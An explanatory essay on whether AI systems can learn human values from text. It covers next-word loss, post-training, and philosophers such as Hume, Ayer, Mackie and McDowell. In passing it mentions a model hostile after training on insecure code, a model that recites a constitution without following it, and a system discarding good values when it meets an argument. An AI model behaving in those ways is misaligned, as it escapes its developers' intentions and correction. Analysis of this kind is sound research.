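# Whether AI Systems Can Learn Human Values from Text

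## What it would mean to learn values from text

Large language models are AI systems that learn from enormous collections of human writing, and in much of that writing people call things good, bad, fair, rude or wrong. Whether a system can learn human values this way depends partly on what kind of claim a value is. Take two sentences:

- Reading a friend's diary is wrong.
- Most adults in Sweden say that reading a friend's diary is wrong.

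A survey can refute the claim that most Swedish adults think reading a friend's diary is wrong. If a polling firm asked 2,000 randomly chosen Swedish adults and only 600 called it wrong, anyone defending the claim would have to find a flaw in the poll. The same result would not refute the claim that reading a friend's diary is wrong, because someone who believes this can accept the poll and conclude that the other 1,400 respondents are mistaken.

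In *Language, Truth and Logic* (1936), the philosopher A. J. Ayer argued that "right" cannot simply mean "generally approved", because there is no contradiction in holding that some generally approved actions are not right. He also noted that "It is wrong" sometimes expresses the speaker's own moral judgement and sometimes states that a particular society finds the conduct repugnant. A guidebook's warning that it is wrong to wear shoes in a temple, for example, is usually a report of what the worshippers believe. People use such words both ways in writing and seldom indicate which meaning they intend.

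Philosophers disagree about what the bare claim about diaries means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Cognitivism vs. Non-Cognitivism* explains that cognitivists think moral sentences can be true or false, and non-cognitivists deny it. On many views from both camps, though, a Swedish poll would not settle whether to accept the claim.

A *value judgement* is a claim that something is good, bad, right, wrong or appropriate. A *descriptive claim about values* is a claim about what a group of people judges good or bad. Such a descriptive claim is *falsifiable*, meaning that some possible observation would refute it.

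A *consensus* is the judgement that members of a stated group have in common, which researchers usually estimate by an average or a majority. Something is *intersubjective* when it exists because many people accept it and expect one another to accept it, as with money, manners or promises. If every adult in a town privately thought it wrong to read someone else's diary, but did not know that the neighbours agreed, the town would have a consensus. It would not yet have a rule of manners about diaries, because people would not expect one another to follow one.

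Many people hold that values are shared opinions that no observation can refute. On this view, observation can refute a claim about which opinions people share, but not the opinions themselves. A system could get every such claim right and still have no way to tell whether the shared opinions are correct.

### Three senses of "learn"

Engineers use the term *value learning* for inferring what people value from data instead of writing it down as rules. LessWrong's *Value Learning*, an entry on an online forum about reasoning and AI, credits the idea to Daniel Dewey, who in 2011 proposed giving an artificial agent a pool of possible utility functions (rules that score outcomes by how good they are) instead of a single one. The agent would assign a probability to each function based on its past interactions with the world, and would choose actions by their expected value across the pool. Dewey's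 scheme needs evidence about which function is right, and much of the difficulty is working out where that evidence could come from.

The word "learn" also covers three different achievements. A system can *predict* people's values by forecasting their judgements, such as what share of Swedish adults will call reading someone else's diary wrong. It can *extend* those values by judging new cases as the same people would. For example, not many people have written about whether one may read the diary of a friend who has gone missing, or have a phone summarise a friend's old letters. A system can also *adopt* a value, which means that the value guides its actions. For example, an assistant program searching a shared computer for a train ticket might come across a diary and leave it closed because it is private.

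A system can predict people's judgments, extend their values to new cases, or act as those values require without doing the other two. A blackmailer is very good at predicting how people will judge the contents of a diary, but he hasn't adopted their values. A system might reproduce survey answers on familiar questions from memory and then misjudge a less familiar case, such as whether to read a missing friend's diary. And a password keeps a diary closed without learning anything, so good behaviour in one situation is weak evidence that a system has adopted a value.

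Extending a principle to a new case is partly factual work. Ayer observed that once two people condemn every action of a certain type, whether a particular action belongs to that type is a question of fact. If betraying a confidence is wrong, whether summarising the letters betrays one depends on facts such as what the friend expected when she wrote them. Extending is harder when two accepted principles conflict, as privacy and safety do in the case of the missing friend.

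Predicting human values, extending them to new cases and adopting them each require a different test. Researchers can check a system's predictions against a survey. To test extension, they need cases that the training text does not already answer and people willing to judge them. To test adoption, they have to observe what the system does, preferably when nobody has just asked it about the value in question. The answer to whether AI systems can learn values from text may therefore be yes for one sense of "learn" and no, or not yet, for another.

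### What the training signal rewards

Developers build a language model in stages. In *pretraining*, they train it to predict the next piece of text. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of research on general-purpose AI, this involves billions or trillions of examples and weeks or months of computation on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a *base model*, which continues whatever text it receives, whether that is the first half of an advice column or of a blackmail letter.

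Suppose people continue the phrase "Reading a friend's diary without asking is" with "wrong" 90 times in 100 and with "fine" the other 10. Before seeing each continuation, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next word. Real models assign probabilities to many thousands of word fragments, but two words are enough for this example. The model's loss on each continuation is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that came next, measured in nats. The loss is zero if that probability was 1 and grows as the probability falls. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the average loss.

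If *q* is the probability that the model gives to "wrong", its average loss over the hundred continuations is

−0.9 ln *q* − 0.1 ln(1 − *q*).

| Probability of "wrong" | Probability of "fine" | Average loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.693 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.325 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.470 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 2.083 |

The model that splits its probability evenly has a loss of 0.693, and the one that matches the writers has a loss of 0.325. No other value of *q* gives a lower loss, because the slope, −0.9/*q* + 0.1/(1 − *q*), is zero only at *q* = 0.9. The remaining 0.325 comes from the writers' disagreement, and more training on this phrase alone won't remove it. In the row for 0.99, the model is nearly certain that diary-reading is wrong, and its loss is higher than at 0.9 because it gives too little probability to the view of the ten writers who think it fine.

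So the signal rewards matching what people write, whether or not they are right. Had 90 writers in 100 put "fine", the same calculation would have pushed the model towards "fine" just as firmly, and the lowest possible loss would again have been 0.325. (What people write is also not always what they think, which is a separate problem.)

In practice, the phrase about diaries always appears in context, such as after a paragraph by an anxious parent or in a jealous character's dialogue in a novel, and the model lowers its loss by using that context. It seems to acquire many descriptive claims about what a certain kind of writer tends to say about values in a certain kind of text, rather than a single verdict on diaries. This is a fairly pure form of prediction. Pretraining also gives some reward for extension to new cases, since most sentences in a large body of text are new and a model cannot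 get far by memorising old ones, but the loss does not reward adoption of the values.

Developers try to shape a model's conduct during *post-training*, partly through further training on chosen examples and partly through reinforcement learning, which rewards desirable outputs and penalises undesirable ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes reinforcement learning from human feedback, where the reward is based on people's preferences between outputs, from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which developers use where a task requires factual correctness, as in mathematics or programming. A computer can check whether code works by running it. Nobody has a comparable procedure for checking "reading a friend's diary is wrong", so for value judgements developers rely on people's ratings, other models' ratings, or a written statement of what they want.

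In January 2026 Anthropic published a new "constitution" for its Claude models, a long document describing the values and behaviour it hopes Claude will have. According to *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026), the company uses the document directly in training, to generate synthetic data and to rank the model's responses. This is still learning from text, but from text written to change how a model acts. Anthropic concedes that Claude's outputs might not always live up to the document. A model may well be able to recite a constitution that it does not reliably follow, in which case it has learned to predict the contents without adopting the values.

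### What alignment researchers mean by "values"

*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the researchers who build these methods have mostly not settled what they are trying to teach. Alignment is the effort to make AI systems act in accordance with human values or intentions. The reviewers began with four highly cited papers on training models from human feedback, collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite them, and kept the 94 papers in which value alignment is a central concern. Two annotators then read each of these papers and answered a list of questions about it.

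They found that 79% of the papers neither define nor describe values, and 91% do not specify whose values they mean. Preferences stand in for values in 82% of the papers, while 9% start from principles, and 90% treat values as measurable. One group, studying how weaker systems might supervise stronger ones, openly set the question aside, writing that there was "no need to solve human values" first. More usefully, the researchers who trained an early instruction-following version of GPT-3 stated that they had aligned it to the preferences of a specific group, mostly their own labellers and researchers, and not to human values more broadly.

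Some of these percentages are less reliable than others. The annotators agreed 75% of the time on whether a paper defines value, but Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance (1 is perfect, 0 is chance), averaged only 0.22 on that question, although kappa tends to run low when most answers fall on one side. The figures on preferences and measurability are firmer, with agreement of 86% and 89%. The annotators agreed only 51% of the time on whether papers treat values as fixed or changing, so the review's finding that 53% treat them as fixed probably deserves little weight. The choice of starting papers also affects the results, because one of the four has "human preferences" in its title, and papers that cite it are more likely than most to work with preferences. The sample stops in 2024, so it doesn't measure how common written constitutions have become since. Even so, if anything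 close to four in five papers don't explain what they mean by "value", the field has a problem that better sampling is unlikely to remove.

Substituting preferences for values matters because it loses the rater's reasons. In this literature, a preference is an ordering, recorded when a rater sees two responses and picks one. Suppose two raters both choose the response that advises against opening the diary, one because she thinks opening it would betray a friend, the other because the answer is shorter and easier to read. Their choices look the same in the data. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) argues more generally that preferences bundle values together with other signals and carry no record of why anyone holds them. This may be harmless for predicting choices while new questions resemble the old ones, but it is a real loss when extending values to a new case, such as the missing friend's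 diary. The rater's reason would indicate how she will judge that case, where the shorter answer might be the wrong guide.

Smart and colleagues build here on *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2024), which calls the dominant approach "preferentist". The reviewers summarise this approach as assuming that preferences represent human values adequately, that being rational means maximising the satisfaction of one's preferences, and that fitting AI systems to preference data is a sound way to make them safe. One can reject all three assumptions and still think a system could learn values from text. People arguing about diaries give reasons, raise exceptions and change their minds, and writing preserves much of this, whereas a click on the better of two answers does not.

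### The sceptical argument

One argument concludes that nothing can learn value judgements, from text or any other source. Its first premise is that no observation can show a value judgement to be false. Its second is that learning, as opposed to copying, requires some way for the learner to check its guesses and discover that they were wrong. If the two premises concern the same kind of check, the conclusion follows, and rejecting it means rejecting a premise. If the argument is sound, it applies as much to a child whose parents are teaching her not to read other people's diaries as it does to a machine.

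Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, defended something close to the premise about learning in Patel's 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*. He was discussing language models in general, not their grasp of values. He argued that a learner needs a goal and some feedback on whether it has reached it, and that a language model has neither: "There's no right thing to say." Patel objected that a language model does make predictions about the next piece of text, and revises them when the actual text differs. Sutton answered that the next piece of text is the model's own action, and that the prediction leaves out how the world responds to that action.

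The diary example partly supports each of them. The hundred continuations that people wrote provide a standard for the model, and its loss falls from 0.693 to 0.325 as its predictions come to match them. But if the 90 people who wrote "wrong" are mistaken about diaries, disagreeing with them will not lower the model's loss on those continuations.

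## Philosophical arguments: whether unfalsifiable claims can be learned

Something other than an observation might show a learner that it was wrong, so the sceptical argument needs one more premise than its short form contains. In full it runs:

1. No possible observation would refute a value judgement.
2. If no possible observation would refute a claim, nothing can show a learner that it has got the claim wrong.
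3. A learner can learn a claim, as opposed to copying it, only if something can show the learner when it has got the claim wrong.
4. Therefore nobody and nothing can learn a value judgement.

The argument casts doubt on whether a system can learn which judgements are right. It does not affect the less ambitious goals of prediction and extension, because people's own answers can reveal a system's mistakes in both.

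Adopting a value is a different problem from knowing it. In *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason*, a chapter from the 1740 volume of his *Treatise of Human Nature*, David Hume wrote: "'Tis one thing to know virtue, and another to conform the will to it." He argued that moral judgements move people to act and reason alone does not, so moral judgements don't come from reason alone. If he was right, a system could know every moral judgement people have ever made without tending to follow any of them.

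### Whether observation can refute a value judgement

The premise that no observation can refute a value judgement owes much to Hume. He asked his readers to examine a wilful murder "in all lights". He predicted that they would find motives, passions and thoughts, but no further fact that is the vice, until they looked into themselves and found a feeling of disapproval. He also argued against philosophers who hoped to prove moral truths by reasoning about relations, as mathematicians prove theorems. Nobody blames a sapling that grows from an oak's seed until it overtops and destroys the parent tree, yet its relation to the parent is the same as that of a child who murders a father. Hume concluded that the relation cannot be what makes the murder wrong.

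At the end of the chapter he complained that moralists slide from sentences with "is" to sentences with "ought" and never explain the step. From "this diary is private" and "she will be upset if you read it", it doesn't follow that you ought to leave it closed. You also need something like "you ought not to upset your friends for no good reason". This is a point about deduction, and it is narrower than people often suppose. Once someone accepts one relevant "ought", observation can do much of the remaining work, and a child who picks up her parents' disapproval isn't deducing anything. (A similar gap turns up in mathematical work on inferring what people want from what they do.)

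Hume himself was hardly a sceptic about values. He wrote that when you call an action vicious, you mean only that you feel blame when you contemplate it. Taken literally, this makes value judgements reports on the speaker's psychology, which observation could refute. He also compared vice to colours, which he took to be perceptions in the mind. People nevertheless learn colour words and correct one another's mistakes in bad light. In *An Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), Hume classed those who deny the reality of moral distinctions among "the disingenuous disputants".

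Ayer gave the premise firmer support by denying that moral sentences report anything. On his theory, *emotivism*, "Stealing money is wrong" works like "Stealing money!!", with the exclamation marks conveying horror. He separated expressing a feeling from asserting that one has it. A person can express boredom by tone and gesture without claiming to be bored. Since a moral sentence asserts nothing, no fact about the speaker or the world can refute it. He thought that apparent moral disputes are disputes about facts, such as someone's motives or the likely effects of an action. When two people agree on all the facts and still differ, they have no arguments left and resort to abuse.

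If Ayer was right, moral claims are unfalsifiable because they assert nothing that an observation could refute. The sceptical conclusion, that a machine cannot learn which moral judgements are true, would then matter much less, because no moral judgements would be true.

Peter Geach set out a well-known problem for emotivism in 1965. Someone who says "If reading diaries is wrong, then getting your brother to read one is wrong" has not expressed disapproval of reading diaries. If "wrong" merely expresses disapproval, it seems to have one meaning in that sentence and another in "Reading diaries is wrong", so nobody could combine the two sentences to conclude that getting your brother to read one is wrong. Later non-cognitivists have built elaborate theories to address this problem. Pure emotivism lost support within a generation, and *The Linguistic Retreat from Emotivism*, a Gifford lecture,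 attributes the decline partly to how flagrantly the theory contradicted what people ordinarily mean.

J. L. Mackie took ordinary meaning more seriously and reached an even bleaker result. His *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977) opens with "There are no objective values." According to Mizzoni, in *Moral Realism, Objective Values And J.L. Mackie*, he granted that everyday moral judgements presuppose objective values, and held that those values are mythical. Philosophers call this an *error theory*. Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2019* (2019), a set of course notes, brings out the contrast with Ayer: on Mackie's theory, people who make moral claims are making a mistake, and on Ayer's they are not claiming anything that could be mistaken. (At least one philosopher, in *Mackie Was Not an Error Theorist*, disputes the label.)

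Mackie had two main arguments against objective values. One was that they would be very strange, unlike anything else we know of. The other was that moral disagreement persists in a way that disagreement about physics doesn't. Philosophy Level's *Mackie's Argument from Relativity* quotes his explanation that people approve of monogamy because they live monogamously, not the other way round. This is some evidence against objective values, but it doesn't settle the matter, since people in different circumstances can apply the same principle and reach different rules.

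Mackie's opponents are *moral realists*, who think some moral judgements are true whatever anyone thinks of them. Some realists also think that observation can bear on value judgements. Gilbert Harman challenged that idea in *The Nature of Morality* (1977). He imagined coming round a corner, finding children setting fire to a cat, and seeing at once that it is wrong. Harman argued that your upbringing and psychology are enough to explain that reaction, whereas we need a real particle to explain why a physicist sees a vapour trail in a cloud chamber. Nicholas Sturgeon replied in *Moral Explanations* (1985) that we constantly explain events by moral facts, as when we say that Hitler did what he did because he was morally depraved. He also pointed out that hardly any scientific hypothesis predicts an observation without background assumptions. "Anna is a decent person" predicts that she won't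 read your diary for fun, if we assume that decent people don't do that. If she does, we have to give up one of the two claims.

The background assumption about decent people is itself a moral one, so this kind of testing always relies on some moral beliefs. Sturgeon replied that physicists likewise rely on beliefs about physics when they test physical claims. I don't think this fully answers Harman's worry, because physicists who begin with different assumptions tend to converge.

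Constructivists take a position between realism and the view that morality is mere opinion. *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024) describes a simple version, on which the moral facts are whatever a certain procedure of reflection would settle on, given full information and starting from people's actual moral attitudes. On this view, a whole society can be wrong if its judgements wouldn't survive that reflection.

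Hilary Putnam made a different argument against the premise. In *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy* (2002), he accepted that distinguishing facts from values is often useful, but denied that every claim can be neatly classified as one or the other. His main example was the word "cruel". A parent who says that a child's teacher is very cruel has criticised the teacher. A historian who writes that a king's cruelty provoked a rebellion has used the same word to offer a causal explanation, which documents might refute. The standard reply is that "cruel" combines a description (roughly, causing suffering deliberately) with an attitude of disapproval, and that observation bears only on the description. Philosophers have debated at length whether anyone can actually separate the two, and the answer matters a good deal for machine learning.

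In *Large Language Models are Evidence Against the Fact Value Distinction*, the newsletter writer apxhard goes further than Putnam and argues that language models refute the distinction. apxhard argues that every sentence exists because someone thought it worth writing, so even factual text carries values, and a model that learns to predict the text picks them up. This is plausible, since a recipe's warning about bones in the fish is evidence of what cooks care about. But Hume denied only that anyone can deduce an "ought" from an "is", and a model that exploits correlations in text isn't making that deduction. apxhard also cites the polite, helpful manner of most models. To answer the objection that developers train them to be polite, apxhard points to an experiment in which training on insecure code made a model hostile in general. At most, that experiment shows that good and bad conduct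 are linked inside the model, not that they are linked to facts in the way the essay's argument requires.

### Whether learning needs claims that observation could refute

Karl Popper, the philosopher usually associated with falsifiability, would have rejected the sceptic's use of it. In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934) he proposed it as the criterion that separates empirical science from everything else, including mathematics and metaphysics, and he explicitly denied that it was a test of meaning. In *Conjectures and Refutations* (1963) he argued that people can rationally discuss even an irrefutable philosophical theory by asking what problem it addresses and whether it solves that problem better than its rivals do. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945) he insisted that norms can't be derived from facts, but that this doesn't make them arbitrary. So Popper accepted that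 observation can't refute value judgements, but he thought they were still open to criticism.

Mathematics is the clearest counterexample to the premise that only observation can show a learner to be wrong. If a student thinks 91 is prime, her teacher can correct her by showing that 7 × 13 = 91. No observation would refute the equation. If the student laid out seven rows of thirteen pebbles and counted 92, she would conclude that she had miscounted.

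Ayer's answer was that mathematics spells out the meanings of symbols, so our knowledge of it doesn't show that we can have ethical knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alfred Jules Ayer* explains that he rejected synthetic a priori knowledge, meaning knowledge of substantial truths that doesn't depend on experience. He may be right, but the student has still learned something, and the correction she received still fixed a real mistake.

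A better objection is that mathematicians have proofs, which nearly everyone competent accepts, and moral philosophers have nothing comparable. Hume already complained that philosophers kept promising an ethics that could be proved and had not advanced "a single step" towards it. But moral judgements can be checked for consistency, which constrains a learner, though less than a proof would. If you think it wrong to read a friend's diary but fine to read her letters, you should be able to point to a relevant difference. If you can't, you have to give up one of those judgements, although consistency doesn't determine which.

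### How far morality resembles money

Even if values are shared opinions, people could still be wrong about them. Money's worth depends entirely on shared acceptance, and people make mistakes about it every day. For example, the Bank of England withdrew its paper £20 notes in September 2022, and a shopper who thought a month later that they were still legal tender was wrong.

John Searle explained such cases in *The Construction of Social Reality* (1995) by distinguishing brute facts, such as the height of a mountain, from *institutional facts*, which exist because people collectively accept a rule of the form "X counts as Y in context C". For example, certain pieces of printed paper count as money in Britain. Once people accept the rule, it applies to individual cases whether or not anyone notices. In Searle's example, a banknote that falls through a crack in the floor of the printing works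 is money even though nobody has ever thought of it as money. A forgery in your wallet is not money, however confident you are that it is. But people can't all be wrong for long about whether that general type of note is money, because their acceptance is what makes it money.

David Lewis, in *Convention* (1969), explained how such rules can exist without anyone having agreed to them. Suppose two drivers meet on a narrow road, and each gets a payoff of 1 if both keep left or both keep right, and 0 otherwise. Both arrangements are stable because neither driver gains by switching alone, and the payoffs are the same for left and right. Lewis defines a *convention* as a regularity that people follow, expect others to follow, and prefer to follow if others do. Some other regularity must also have been able to serve instead, and all of this must be common knowledge. A careful reader could learn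 nearly all of a country's conventions from its driving manuals, novels and letters of complaint.

We can test how far morality depends on acceptance, as money does, by imagining that the acceptance disappeared. If everybody stopped accepting a banknote, it would become worthless, and nobody would be making a mistake. If everyone in a town came to think it fine to read one another's diaries, some of the wrong would probably disappear too, because people would stop confiding in diaries and no longer feel betrayed. But if everyone in the town came to approve of torturing prisoners for fun, most of us would say the town had become much worse. And people who refuse to torture don't usually do so on condition that others refuse too.

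Dale and Saad make a similar distinction. They note that we don't worry that evolution has misled us about etiquette, because we think our attitudes determine what good etiquette is, and would still have determined it if they had been different. Many rules seem to be only partly conventional. For example, convention partly determines which papers count as private, but the reason for respecting someone's privacy seems less conventional. The view that values are shared opinions therefore fits manners quite well but is a poor fit for cruelty.

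### Whether evaluative words have a pattern to learn

John McDowell doubted that a word like "cruel" can always be separated into a description and an attitude. If it could, a machine could learn the description from examples and leave the attitude to us. In *Non-Cognitivism and Rule-Following* (1981), he imagined an outsider trying to master a community's evaluative word without entering into the concerns that give the word its point. He saw no reason to think that the things the community calls by that word share any feature the outsider could pick out. A nickname, a silence and a beating can all be cruel, while a surgeon's incision usually isn't. Philosophers call this claim *shapelessness*, meaning that only someone who understands the evaluation can see how the instances belong together.

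Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith replied in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000) that people learn words like "right" from a limited number of examples and then apply them to new cases. They argued that this ability would be a mystery if right actions had no pattern in their descriptive features.

If actions are described by 20 yes-or-no features, such as whether anyone gets hurt and whether anyone consented, there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible kinds of action. If a separate flip of a fair coin decided whether each kind was cruel, a learner who had memorised a million of the verdicts would still get only half of the remaining 48,576 right on average. Speakers do far better than that with far fewer examples, so they must have learned some pattern in which actions count as cruel.

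McDowell's defenders can agree that speakers have learned to recognize something, but say that only participants in the practice can see it. Both sides may be partly right. The descriptive features could follow a pattern that is much too complicated to write down as a definition, and a competent speaker might follow it without being able to state it. A language model doesn't need a definition, so the lack of one is less of an obstacle to it than to a programmer writing rules.

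The model is also not quite McDowell's outsider, because its training text includes the insiders' own uses of "cruel", with their reasons, excuses and corrections of one another. A further question is whether a system that may never have felt anything can enter into the insiders' concerns by reading this text. The pattern claim can be tested. If models trained on text classify unfamiliar cases of cruelty as people do, then there was a pattern in the text to find. If they succeed on stock examples but fail on strange ones, that would be some evidence for McDowell.

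### What a perfect reader would learn

If a system read everything ever written and drew every conclusion the text supports, what it still lacked would depend on what values are.

| Theory of value | What the reader would learn | What it could still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Hume: vice is a matter of feeling in the observer | Which actions arouse blame, and in whom | The feeling itself, and the motive that comes with it |
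| Ayer: moral sentences express attitudes | Who expresses which attitudes, and the facts they argue over | The attitudes, but no moral truths, since there are none |
| Error theory | The whole practice, and the case against its presuppositions | Nothing about objective values, since there are none |
| Moral realism | What people have believed about right and wrong, and why | Truths nobody has recognised, and which side is right in some disputes |
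| Constructivism | The attitudes from which reflection starts | Where reflection would end, if nobody has taken it that far |
| Values as conventions | Nearly all the rules | Rules too new, or too obvious, for anyone to have written down |
| McDowell: shapelessness | Every recorded use of words like "cruel" | The concerns that hold those uses together, if reading can't supply them |

A model trained on text could miss the most if moral realism is true, though how much depends on the kind of realism. R. M. Hare asked his readers to compare a world that contains objective values with one in which those values have been annihilated but people go on caring about the same things. He thought there was no real difference. Mackie replied that there is, because only the first world contains something that "backs up and validates" some of what people care about. If people in both worlds behave identically,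 they also write identical books, and training on those books would produce the same model. Nobody could determine from the text which world it came from, but the people living there couldn't tell either, so this is no special handicap for a machine. The comparison doesn't apply to Sturgeon's kind of realism, in which moral facts have effects and removing them would change what people do and write.

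### When the consensus is mistaken

Slavery is the hardest test for learning values from text. For most of recorded history, most people who wrote about slavery accepted it. A model trained only on writing from before 1700 would lower its loss by reproducing that acceptance. Almost everyone now thinks those writers were badly wrong, and most of the theories above leave some room for that judgment. A realist can say that the old consensus was false, and a constructivist can say that it would not have survived informed reflection. Ayer could say that he deplored it and that it rested on false beliefs, but not that it was a mistake in any further sense. Someone who thinks morality is entirely conventional has the most trouble. It was an institutional fact in Virginia that enslaved people counted as property, and if acceptance also settles right and wrong, then slavery was not wrong there. Many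 philosophers would treat this as a reason to reject the theory.

The old texts also contain dissent. Aristotle, who defended slavery in the *Politics*, recorded that others thought it contrary to nature and therefore unjust. In 1688, four settlers in Germantown, Pennsylvania, protested to their fellow Quakers that slaveholders broke the rule of treating others as we want to be treated. Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, pointed out in an 1852 speech that Virginia punished a Black man with death for seventy-two crimes and a white man for only two of them. He argued that a state that holds a man responsible for his crimes has already conceded that he is a moral and intellectual being.

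A perfect reader could follow Douglass's argument, which starts from what slaveholders already accepted and shows that they were inconsistent. But slaveholders who took the golden rule seriously could resolve the inconsistency either by freeing their slaves or by telling themselves that the people they owned were natural inferiors to whom the rule didn't fully apply. Many did the latter. Part of the case against this rationalization was factual, since claims about the inferior abilities of Black people were false, and books and speeches by people who had escaped slavery were evidence against those claims. A system that cared about consistency and got its facts right would have had good reason to side with the abolitionists, but it would have had no further argument to offer a slaveholder who admitted all the facts and didn't care.

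The "consensus" was also limited to people who could publish. The 1860 census counted 402,406 enslaved people in South Carolina, out of a population of 703,708. If nearly all of them judged their enslavement wrong, which seems a safe assumption, then most people in the state thought slavery there was wrong, though its newspapers gave readers the opposite impression. So part of what looks like a mistaken consensus was a biased sample. This doesn't fully solve the problem, since there have surely been societies where a real majority approved of slavery, but a learner should ask who wrote the text before treating its average opinion as a shared judgement.

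Sturgeon used slavery to argue that moral facts can explain historical ones. Large-scale opposition to slavery arose mainly in Britain, France and North America, and one explanation, which he admitted was controversial, is that the slavery practised in British and French America was much worse than earlier forms. A sceptic will say that the whippings and broken families explain the opposition, and that "worse" adds only our disapproval. If realists like Sturgeon are right, the historical record contains evidence of slavery's wrongness as well as of people's opinions about it.

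### Evolution as a reason for doubt

Some people wrote down their objections to slavery, but if natural selection built a bias into everyone, the text might contain no dissent. Dale and Saad ask what such biases would mean for AI, and begin with a thought experiment adapted from the philosopher Richard Joyce. In it, you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, then discover that someone once gave you a pill designed to produce that belief. The belief may still be true by luck, but you no longer have a good reason to hold it. *Evolutionary debunking arguments* treat natural selection as the pill. They claim that selection shaped our values and that it doesn't track moral truth, and conclude that our values lack justification.

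Some debunking arguments target all moral beliefs. Sharon Street argued in 2006 that knowing moral truths would not have helped our ancestors reproduce, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if selection had led us to them. Other arguments target specific attitudes, such as the desire for retribution or the belief that humans matter more than other animals. Dale and Saad call the standing of these arguments "extremely controversial". Those that target all moral beliefs are probably the weakest, because we may have more reason to reject such an argument than to give up everything we believe about right and wrong.

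Debunking arguments complicate the premise that observation can't bear on values. Evidence about where a judgement came from can weaken our grounds for holding it without showing it to be false. On some theories, observation can also provide evidence against the judgement itself. Dale and Saad give the example of a constructivist who believes that wasting food is always wrong. If certain facts about evolution would lead the constructivist to drop that belief on fully informed reflection, then evidence for those facts is evidence against the belief.

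The arguments create a dilemma for a system that learns from people. If the people it imitates respond incorrectly to evolutionary bias, the system copies the bias. If developers want examples of correct responses, they have to choose between experts who disagree. The opposite failure is also possible, in which a system trained to behave well later encounters a debunking argument and discards values it should have kept. Dale and Saad think this second failure is more dangerous. They would rather have a system that changes its values too little, and leaves people able to correct it, than one that changes them too readily.

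Their tentative proposal is a "parliament" of several AI systems with different outlooks, which can act only when most or all of them agree. In their toy example, developers set up three copies of GPT-4, for example as a utilitarian, a deontologist and a defender of common sense. They show the copies fabricated evidence that evolution explains why we think early death is bad, then ask them to vote on killing someone in exchange for a slightly larger budget. One vote against is enough to stop it. The benefit depends on the members making different mistakes. If each has a 10% chance of wrongly voting yes and their errors are independent, all three do so 0.1% of the time, compared with 10% if they always err together. Three copies of one model, trained on the same text, seem likely to share enough mistakes to weaken the safeguard.

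### Evolution as a definition of values

In *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology*, a forum post from December 2025, Roger Dearnaley proposes that "human values" should mean the preferences about outcomes that humans evolved to have as social animals. These include personal wants, such as wanting all the money in a bank, and the compromises that let people live together, such as not taking it. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky had earlier proposed aiming for what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster", but Dearnaley finds that too vague to start a research project with. Researchers can at least use evidence to answer questions in evolutionary psychology.

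Dearnaley acknowledges that this sidesteps Hume's is-ought problem. What humans evolved to prefer is a factual question, so an AI system could treat human writing as evidence about it and test hypotheses in the ordinary way. He also doesn't expect a complete ranking of outcomes. If evolved intuitions put a free society and a cohesive one both above extinction, but don't rank the two societies against each other, then a system that prefers either society is compatible with human values, and one that prefers extinction is not. Dearnaley thinks this *partial ordering* leaves a good deal for individual societies to decide.

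Dearnaley says one might describe much of the science as plausible just-so hypotheses. He also concedes that some evolved preferences, like the taste for sugar and fat, now harm us. To deal with those, he asks what people would want if they knew more and thought faster, which is Yudkowsky's proposal again. A commenter on *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* pointed this out, and Dearnaley largely agreed, but he maintained that evolution gives a firmer starting point.

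Other commenters objected that human values conflict, so copying them into a machine could not make it good or safe. Dearnaley answered that his definition covers only the values nearly everyone shares. His view that people should not give AI systems moral weight caused a sharper dispute. He presented it as practical advice, not a moral claim, but a critic replied that it was plainly a moral claim and that he should admit it. The critic has a point, because "If you do this, everyone may die" is a factual prediction, and turning it into advice requires the value judgement, however uncontroversial, that everyone dying would be bad.

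Ayer's objection to equating "right" with "generally approved" also applies to the definition itself, since we can say without contradiction that we evolved to want something bad. One commenter gave the example of tribalism. Evolution seems to have favoured loyalty to one's own group, and concern for all of humanity came late. A learner that took evolved preferences as its target might have learned to treat enslaving foreigners as largely acceptable. Dearnaley replied that in a connected world with nuclear weapons, it makes sense to count the whole species, and its pets, as the tribe. This reasoning makes sense for people who want to survive, but the commenter pointed out that technologically advanced groups are fighting one another anyway, and no fact about human evolution implies that they should stop.

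## Philosophical arguments: whether values can be understood without experience or correction

Some critics who say that language models lack "grounding" mean that a model's words have no connection to anything outside language, so it could use "cruel" correctly without understanding it. Others mean that nothing corrects the model when it gets a value wrong. Either problem can occur without the other. A woman blind from birth has friends who correct her when she misuses a colour word, though she has never seen colour. A hermit knows what pain feels like, but nobody tells him when he is being cruel.

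### The dictionary and the octopus

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad described the *symbol grounding problem* in a 1990 paper of that name. He asked readers to imagine learning Chinese as a first language from only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Every definition consists of more Chinese characters, so looking one up only leads to others. Harnad concluded that a learner must connect some words to things through the senses, and can then learn many others by description. Someone who can already recognise horses and stripes can learn "zebra" from the phrase "a horse with stripes", and will recognise a zebra on first seeing one.

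In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied a similar argument to language models. They defined meaning as the relation between expressions and what speakers use them to communicate, which is usually about something outside language. They argued that a system trained only on the expressions cannot learn that relation.

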